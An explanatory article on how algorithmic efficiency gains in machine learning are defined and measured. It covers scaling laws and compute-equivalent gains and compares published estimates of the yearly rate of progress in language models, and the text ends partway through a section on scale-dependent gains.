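# How large algorithmic efficiency gains in machine learning are found, measured and missed

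## What counts as an algorithmic efficiency gain

An algorithmic efficiency gain is an improvement in method that lets a machine learning developer reach the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same computation. Developers can also improve a model by training it with more computing power, and language models have progressed through both. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that better methods saved a large amount of computation between 2012 and 2023, and that growth in computing power contributed even more to progress.

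Algorithmic efficiency gains vary greatly in size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much computing power, sometimes about 2 times, and once in a while about 10 times. Developers can't measure these ratios directly, so they measure how well a model performs and convert the result into a ratio of computing power. Much of the disagreement over the size of gains, and much of the difficulty of noticing them, comes from that conversion.

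### Loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, Ho and colleagues use a standard approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 budget close to this, taken from the trend among notable models.

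Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens of a text.

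Developers normally compute the loss on held-out data, text that they kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorizing. Two losses are comparable only if they were computed on the same text, split into tokens the same way. A model that fits one kind of writing well may not fit another, which is why Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 domains of English and code. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the loss, because longer tokens are harder to predict and so the same text yields a different average. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this as an objection to comparing companies by their losses.

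The loss changes within a narrow range. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the company's main test set, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

When a developer trains a series of models of increasing size with one training recipe (the full set of choices behind a model: architecture, optimizer, settings and data), the loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. A common form is

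L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and k and a are constants that the developer estimates from the runs. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove. Many words could reasonably follow "I really like", and no amount of training reveals which one a stranger wrote. Gundlach and colleagues set E at 1.9 for their web text and cite other fits between 1.68 and 2.01. The rest, kC^(−a), is the reducible loss. It shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent a fixes how fast.

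### From loss to compute

Now take a second recipe, better than the first. On a graph with compute along the bottom (in powers of ten) and loss up the side, its curve lies to the left, because each level of loss costs less. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves, read as a ratio: the factor by which the old recipe's compute must grow to match the new recipe's performance. Researchers also call it a compute multiplier. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, spell out how to obtain it:

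1. Train a model with the old method and compute C, and record its performance.
2. Train with the new method and the same C, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 usually involves extrapolation, since few developers will pay for a larger run of a method they have just replaced. The procedure also assumes that both models use their compute as well as possible. If the old recipe ran with badly chosen settings, some of the apparent gain comes from correcting them. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of C instead of a single number, because some gains grow with the size of the training run.

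Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe, so the figure is meaningful only if the reference is named. For example, a run of 10²² FLOP with a recipe ten times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 10²³ FLOP, because the reference recipe would need ten times the operations to perform as well.

If the new recipe multiplies the value of every operation by g, and leaves E and a unchanged, its loss is E + k(gC)^(−a). The reducible part is then g^(−a) times its previous size. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, Amodei's three sizes of improvement lower the reducible loss by about 0.9% for a gain of 1.2, 3.4% for a gain of 2, and 11% for a gain of 10.

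These changes look even smaller in the total loss, so a very large efficiency gain can look like a small improvement. Suppose that E is 1.9 and the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.40, so that only 0.50 is reducible. The tenfold gain lowers the loss to 2.35 and the twofold gain lowers it to 2.38. The 1.2-fold gain, a respectable result for a research team, lowers it by less than 0.005.

The exponent of 0.05 is on the low side. Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.067 for LSTMs, an older network design, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They also cite a value of 0.154 from earlier work with different data and a different tokenizer. A larger exponent makes the same gain easier to see:

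| Compute-equivalent gain | Fall in reducible loss, a = 0.05 | a = 0.093 | a = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 6.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 11% | 19% | 30% |

The table can also be used in reverse, to infer a compute-equivalent gain from a drop in loss, but the result depends heavily on the fitted values of the exponent and E. If the reducible loss falls by 10%, the gain is about 8 with an exponent of 0.05, about 3 with 0.093, and about 2 with 0.154. The percentage itself depends on E. A drop of 0.05 from a loss of 2.40 is 10% of the reducible loss if E is 1.9, but only 7% if E is 1.69. At an exponent of 0.05, that difference cuts the inferred gain from about 8 to about 4.

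### Four kinds of efficiency

People use "efficiency" for at least four things, and only one of them moves the curve of loss against training compute.

An algorithmic efficiency gain means getting the same result with fewer operations. In a typical case, Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers to a fixed loss with two ways of marking each token's position in the text. Training with the newer way (rotary encoding) was 44% more efficient than with the original, a factor of about 1.4. OpenAI defined algorithmic efficiency this way in 2020, as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. Later estimates differ in whether they also include better training data.

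Engineers can also get more operations per second out of the same chips. If a chip spends half its time waiting for data, removing the wait doubles the training compute available in a month. The developer moves along the existing curve and gets a better model, as if the budget for chips had doubled. Over a fixed month, the lower loss looks the same as the effect of a twofold algorithmic gain, and only a count of operations separates the two. Training cost in dollars mixes them because it also depends on hardware, hardware utilization and cloud infrastructure, so OpenAI decided not to use it as a measure.

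Efficiency gains can also reduce the computation needed for inference, which means running a finished model. By OpenAI's figures, the image classifier ShuffleNet matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 system, with 18 times less computation per use. Such savings lower prices for customers, but the model may or may not also take less computation to train.

The last kind of gain comes from training after pretraining, when developers fine-tune the model on examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.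 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

In a comment on the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a reader argues that post-training should count as algorithmic efficiency, since a much smaller model with post-training can match a larger one without it. Davidson and colleagues had already quantified this idea, using benchmark scores in place of loss. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, typically for under 1% of the original training cost.

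The measured gain varies widely by task. OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which trains a model on human demonstrations and preferences, gave a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Some techniques also increase the compute used at inference. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9-fold on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. If the old method's score levels off below the new one's, no amount of compute will let it catch up, so the ratio is undefined. Ho and colleagues exclude post-training. Gains in loss and gains in benchmark scores are both valid measures, but multiplying them together requires first checking what each includes.

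### Three techniques that test the definitions

FlashAttention computes attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to the others. The standard method writes a large table of intermediate results to the chip's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in tiles small enough for the fast memory next to the processor, and recomputes some values instead of storing them, but its output is still exact. According to *FlashAttention* (2022), the method performs more operations than the standard one but runs up to 7.6 times faster on the language model GPT-2, because it moves far less data. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the usual speedup as two to three times.

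By the definitions above, FlashAttention increases operations per second. The loss for a given number of operations does not improve, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1 or slightly less. Josephson nevertheless lists FlashAttention among three changes that together gave a small model a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, which makes sense only if "compute" there partly means time. *FlashAttention* also describes the opposite case, approximate methods that greatly reduce the number of operations but often save no time.

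Mixture-of-experts models count as both a training and an inference efficiency gain. A "dense" Transformer uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. In the formula 6ND, N must then be the number of parameters used per token. Engineers often discuss the design as a way to reduce inference compute, but Gundlach and colleagues judge from earlier comparisons that it also reduces training compute, by a factor of up to about 2.

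The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which uses this design, took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The ratio of 11 is not a reliable measure of compute-equivalent gain, because chip-hours don't separate the effect of the router from that of mixed-precision training, to which Josephson partly attributes the saving. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, so a chip can perform more operations per second.

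Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is the most awkward of the three to classify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites DistilBERT, which preserved 97% of the capabilities of its teacher BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's training, the efficiency gain is about 30-fold, but training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Later developers can still save compute this way, so the gain counts as catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Distillation does not reduce the compute needed to reach that level for the first time. It may also reduce quality. Microsoft (2026) grants that distilled capability is faster to acquire, but trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on the principle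 that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", partly because it finds imitated intelligence harder to steer.

### Three ways to miss a gain

A large gain can go unnoticed in three quite different senses.

A better recipe may still be undiscovered. In that case there is only one curve, and its shape doesn't show how much further left the better recipe's curve would lie. The scaling law includes a minimum loss, E, but no minimum for the compute a future method would need to reach a given loss.

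A developer may be losing an efficiency gain without knowing it, because of poorly chosen settings or a silent training fault, meaning a software or hardware error that worsens a run without stopping it. At an exponent of 0.05, a fault that wastes half the compute raises the reducible loss by about 3.5%. In the example above, the run would end at a loss of 2.42 instead of 2.40. The developer will notice the difference only if they have a trustworthy prediction of the loss the run should have reached.

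A developer may also have a gain that outsiders don't know about. The public can test a released model but rarely learns its training compute, which companies have reason to keep secret. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's losses "took some consideration", since they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Even that disclosure plots loss against dates rather than compute. Raschka, who welcomed it, asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the x-axis. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better training recipes and how much from larger runs.

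## Estimating the rate of progress from past models

Researchers use records of past models to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. Each record needs a measure of the model's performance, its training compute and its release date. Older papers and public databases give the training compute of hundreds of models, or enough information to calculate it. For language models, the best-known estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers measured, and the rest comes from limited data and the assumptions they needed to interpret it.

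### One level of accuracy

The simplest method is to choose one level of performance and find the model that reaches it with the least compute at each date. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which put the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images in the standard ImageNet collection. They measured how much compute later designs needed to reach the same accuracy, working mostly with open-source versions. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, MobileNet (2017) 11 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less.

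A 44-fold gain in seven years means that the compute required halved about every 15 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Better data did not contribute, because the classifiers were trained on the same image collection. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, so their estimate leaves out the compute used to search for a good design. They also pointed out that their method cannot measure the progress made by AlexNet itself, since no earlier model had reached its accuracy.

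"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found much faster gains over shorter periods. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute one year later. A retrained version of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 surpassed the original with 5 times less compute after three months.

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a different method to estimate progress in image classifiers. They fitted one formula to many models at once, relating performance to compute, data and date. Ho and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu found algorithmic improvements halved the required compute every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. They attributed between 25% and 70% of the total gain in performance to algorithms, which is a wide range given that the field has unusually good records.

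### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied this method to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own evaluations, and kept the 231 models for which they knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. Those models span eight orders of magnitude of compute. The losses were measured on three standard test sets, two of Wikipedia articles and one called Penn Treebank. In the main analysis, the researchers used at most three models from any one paper, so that they would not count many related models as independent evidence.

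They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training it on too little text. A, B, α and β are constants to estimate.

The next step is to bring in the date. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger, and as if it had read more text, by an amount that grows exponentially with time:

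N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates of progress. If α′ is 0.35 a year, a model with 1 billion parameters published two years after the reference year performs like a model with 2 billion parameters built with the reference year's methods. Effective model size and effective data then replace N and D in the scaling law.

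The fit estimates how quickly the size-related error shrinks each year and how quickly it shrinks as models grow. Dividing the first rate by the second gives α′, and the same calculation for data gives β′. Because training compute is about 6ND, α′ and β′ add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

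Researchers can write this kind of formula in many ways. Progress might act only through model size or only through data, each test set might need its own constants, or the exponents might change over time. Ho and colleagues compared 15 such forms, in about 90 variants, by leave-one-out cross-validation: they fitted each variant to all the models except one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred form gives each test set its own A and B but uses the same pair of exponents and the same pair of progress rates for all of them. It explained about 91% of the variation in the losses of the left-out models. A form with two more parameters had a slightly lower prediction error, 0.0485 against 0.0486, but they judged the improvement too small to justify the extra parameters. Like most of the variants, the preferred form sets E to zero because the data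 were too noisy to estimate it, and the researchers checked that this hardly changed the rate of progress.

The estimated doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an annual gain of about 2.7-fold (interval 1.8 to 6.4), which most later authors round to 3-fold. Together, the ten best-performing forms gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. These figures include gains from better training data, which the formula cannot separate from gains from better use of the same data.

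In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues again report a halving about every 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one from the same analysis, but Anson Ho, one of the two first authors, explains in a post for Epoch AI that the team recalculated the interval after updating the data. It came out wider, while the central estimate stayed the same. The updated interval corresponds to a gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Ho's post gives it as a 95% interval rather than a 90% one.

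Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that progress in pretraining between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. But they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. This is unsurprising, because nobody in 2014 spent a modern training budget on the methods of the time. The estimate therefore rests on the assumption that old methods would have kept improving with scale along the fitted curve, an assumption that later experiments have challenged.

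### Time and compute rise together

The main statistical difficulty is that newer models usually have both better training recipes and more compute. If the two always advanced in step, no amount of data on past models could show how much each contributed to performance.

A simplified example shows how serious this is. Suppose that reducible loss falls by 12% a year at the frontier, while training compute doubles every six months, the historical rate that Ho and colleagues cite, and so grows fourfold a year. To find the algorithmic gain, a researcher asks how much effective compute must have grown to produce a 12% fall, and divides by four. The answer depends on the scaling exponent a:

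| Assumed exponent a | Growth in effective compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 24-fold | 6.1-fold |
| 0.05 | 13-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.075 | 5.5-fold | 1.4-fold |

If every model lay exactly on the trend, all three rows would fit the data equally well. A small error in the exponent would make rapid algorithmic progress look slow, or the reverse.

Comparing large and small models released at the same time helps separate the effect of compute from that of the date. The data of Ho and colleagues contain some of this variety, but Epoch AI, where several of them worked, lists the fact that scale and algorithms advanced together among the study's limitations. When the researchers removed the Transformers and refitted the formula to the remaining models, the central estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval was wide enough to include negative values, which would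 mean that methods got worse. Versions of the formula whose exponents changed over time predicted the held-out losses almost as well as the preferred version. The data therefore give little basis for deciding whether better methods shifted the scaling curve or made it steeper.

Estimating the effect of compute from models of the same age also assumes that everyone's recipes are equally good on a given date, which Ho admits in the Epoch AI post is "clearly false". A company with a large budget may also employ better researchers, and the fit then attributes some of the gains from their methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies instead spend heavily to make up for weak methods, the fit overestimates it. Parker Whitfill, another researcher in this area, argued that growth could be as much as nine times slower than the published estimate. For a rate of 3-fold a year,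 a growth rate nine times lower means a gain of only about 13% a year. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

One remedy is to estimate the effect of compute from model families, groups of models that one developer trained at several sizes with nearly the same recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. The paper assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, measures the slope within families, and attributes the rest of each model's score to the quality of its recipe. It finds a gain of about 6-fold a year. However, the slope comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama, and the possible gain ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the family. A different statistical procedure in the paper gives 20-fold. The paper leaves distilled models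 out of its main analysis but does not try to remove the effect of better data.

### The 60-fold estimate

The threshold method that Hernandez and Brown used does not require a scaling exponent. A December 2025 analysis on an online forum used this method to measure catch-up progress among language models released since 2023.

The analyst took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and performance scores from an index that averaged ten benchmarks, produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 points and so on), the analyst listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through those records. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress at that threshold. A weighted average of the slopes was 57-fold a year, usually quoted as 60-fold, so the required compute halved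 every two months. The median slope was much lower, at 16-fold a year.

Overall, the analyst expected a 20-fold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI lists this estimate beside the median in its survey of estimates. The median summarizes the data better than the 60-fold figure because the weights behind that figure were subjective.

The individual slopes ranged from about 2-fold a year to about 30,000-fold. The steepest was for the threshold of 45 points, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, apparently with much less compute. The two companies already had recipes of different quality, and the method counted that difference as progress made in a week. In an even more extreme case given by Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth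 as much compute to train. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

Critics of the analysis first suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely regarded as inefficient for their size, had produced the high result. The analyst removed them and obtained an average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold, and the critic who had raised the point withdrew it. Other objections stand:

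- Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and newer training data are more likely to contain the test questions.
- Many newer models reason at length before answering. The extra inference compute raises their scores, but the analysis counts only training compute.
- The compute of important closed models, such as OpenAI's o1, is unknown. If o1 reached a threshold first and took less compute than Grok 3, the line for that threshold starts too high and falls too steeply.

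The critic and the analyst disagreed more about the method than about the rate. The critic forecast that the compute needed to reach a particular score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, and the analyst forecast about 20-fold.

Catch-up progress also differs from algorithmic progress at the frontier, which is the improvement in the best attainable model when compute stays the same. Followers can use distillation, and they know in advance that a goal is attainable. Their speed helps predict how soon a dangerous capability will become cheap, but it is much less useful for predicting how quickly new capabilities would appear if computing power stopped growing.

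### Prices as a substitute for compute

Companies publish their prices even when they keep their training compute secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used these prices to estimate progress in inference. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast this cost fell at a constant score, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

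The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. Prices can also fall because competition reduces profit margins or because chips get cheaper. To exclude the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so they should sell for little more than they cost to run. The cost of using them fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Dividing by 1.43, to account for hardware costs that fall 30% a year, leaves 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. The researchers' main estimate is therefore that algorithmic progress, including better training data and distillation, is about 3-fold a year.

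That number depends heavily on which models are included. Using all the open-weight models in the sample, instead of only those that set a new record for score or cost, lowers the adjusted rate to 1.9-fold a year on mathematics and to 0.85-fold on the science questions, meaning that costs there rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers often build models for speed or for other tasks, so an average over all models need not follow the technical frontier. That is reasonable, but it means the result is an estimate for the most cost-effective models only.

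This estimate and that of Ho and colleagues are both about 3-fold partly by coincidence, also because the inference price for a given score can fall while the training compute for that score rises. This happens when a developer trains a small model on far more text than would be most efficient, to get a model that is cheaper to run.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found a later and larger decline by tracking the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, with rates of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI o3 model in January 2025 and 0.04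 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The estimates do not remove the effects of cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins, so the 13-fold decline measures what customers pay and is not an upper limit on either training efficiency or inference efficiency.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a far lower figure by estimating how list prices per token vary with capability across the whole market. Zhu found that the price at constant capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a factor of only 1.7. Most of the gap arises because Zhu's index tracks the general level of prices, including those of expensive models that remain on sale, rather than the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Tokens are also an imperfect unit, because a newer model may need more or fewer of them for the same task. An earlier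 Epoch AI analysis, also based on prices per token, had found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

### Which differences are real disagreements

| Estimate | Constant level of performance | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AlexNet's accuracy on images | Training compute | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three sets of text | Pretraining compute | about 3 |
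| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | Training compute | 6 |
| December 2025 catch-up analysis | Average of ten benchmarks | Lowest training compute so far | 16 (median), 60 (weighted mean) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Inference cost, adjusted for hardware and competition | about 3 |
| Roodman | Score on one benchmark | Lowest inference cost so far | 13 |
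| Zhu | Estimated capability | General level of prices per token | 1.7 |

In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about 4-fold a year. His figure covers the overall change in what a developer gets for its money, including more efficient use of hardware, and he published no data to support it. It is compatible with most of the estimates in the table.

The 3-fold and 60-fold estimates for training compute conflict less than they appear to. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining loss up to 2023, before reasoning models existed. The catch-up analysis covers later years and benchmark scores, which also improve through post-training and distillation. The rate of progress also depends on how recently models first reached a performance level. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that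 companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. OpenAI's older results show a similar pattern in training compute, which doesn't depend on prices: a 5-fold gain in three months for Dota 2, 8-fold in a year for Go, and 1.7-fold a year over seven years for AlexNet. Those are different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the catch-up analysis relied mainly on levels that models had first reached within the previous year or two, and this alone would push its estimate up.

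The two price studies of the cheapest models conflict only slightly. For mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval runs from 5-fold to 26-fold, which includes Roodman and Bye's 16- to 19-fold. Zhu's result is harder to reconcile, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fall more slowly than the threshold studies found, and the overall index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish any decline. However, Zhu had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

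Zhu also found a weakness that may affect other studies built on capability scores. Six of the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones on Zhu's scale showed signs of contamination, meaning that test questions had probably leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under the most common correction for measurement error it lowered the estimated annual price decline by 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, more than half of its value. The distances between models' scores can change even when their ranking does not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depends on those distances, while the threshold methods use only whether a model passed a given score.

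The most important disagreement is about the rate of progress at the frontier. Three methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave central estimates of 6-, 10- and 20-fold a year for much the same models, so changing the method alone can more than triple the estimate. Across the estimates that Ho surveyed for Epoch AI, the error bars extend from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. None of these estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about the compute it takes. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess for all of training, including better data, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from one day to the next.

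Ho still thinks the gain is several-fold a year, because quite different methods all show rapid progress, as do individual comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from which Ho estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. His best guess of 10-fold is harder to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady 10-fold gain would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs are too similar for new algorithms alone to explain that, and Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few improvements whose value grew as training runs became larger.

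## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

A scale-invariant gain multiplies the value of training compute by the same factor in runs of every size. On a log-log graph of reducible loss against compute, the old and new recipes then give parallel lines. A scale-dependent gain changes with the amount of training compute, so the lines have different slopes, and the horizontal distance between them usually widens as compute increases.

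The table below shows both patterns for invented recipes. In the parallel pair, both recipes have a scaling exponent of 0.06. In the diverging pair, the new recipe has an exponent of 0.09.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, parallel lines | Gain, diverging lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3 | 3 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3 | 30 |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 300 |
| 10²² | 3 | 3,000 |

The right-hand column follows from the scaling law. Suppose that the old recipe's reducible loss is k₁C^(−a₁) and the new recipe's is k₂C^(−a₂), with the same irreducible loss. A run with the new recipe and compute C reaches a loss that the old recipe needs a different amount of compute, C′, to match:

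k₁C′^(−a₁) = k₂C^(−a₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, compute is raised to the power of zero and the gain is constant. If they differ, the gain is proportional to a nonzero power of compute. With exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, the gain grows as the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute has a gain 10 times larger.

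Lines with different slopes also cross, in this example near 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁴ FLOP, the old recipe needs only 30% as much compute as the new one to do equally well, so a developer who tried the new recipe only at that size would reject it.

The preferred formula of Ho and colleagues uses the same exponents for models from every year, which makes their lines parallel. If a new design made the line steeper, its advantage would grow with the size of the training run, but would appear in the formula as steady progress over time.

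### An early test on small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) argued that the largest historical improvements depended on scale. The team sorted known improvements by whether they helped at every scale or mainly in large runs, then tested several of them on small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. Josephson, one of the researchers, summarized the work in Epoch AI's newsletter and described a version with about 165 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model.

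Three changes that the team expected to help at every scale (layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) gave the combined gain of about 3.5 times. The changes it expected to depend on scale made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. The trend across the two sizes was in the predicted direction, but the scale-dependent changes gave no benefit at either size.

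Sanderson and colleagues drew their evidence for large gains from published results. For the Transformer, they used the translation scores in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about 23 times as much as the base Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸. A larger Transformer performed about as well as an ensemble of older models that had taken about 50 times as much compute. They therefore estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain. However, each comparison covers only one compute budget, so neither can show that the gain grows with scale.

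### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tested that idea directly. To find which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, they began by running ablations, which remove or swap one component to measure its contribution. Starting from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and retuned the learning rate, which sets how large each correction to the model is. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

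| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signal before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

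Even this simple measurement varies between teams. Sanderson and colleagues had put the gain from rotary encoding at 1.7, and an earlier comparison had found 1.1 to 1.3.

The modern recipe, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, was 7.9 times as efficient as the old one at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then searched the literature for gains they could not easily test. They took a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives a gain of about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

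They looked for the rest in scaling experiments. They trained modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form, and LSTMs, which, unlike Transformers, read text one token at a time and carry a summary of what they have read. The models ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The researchers then fitted a scaling law to each design's best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

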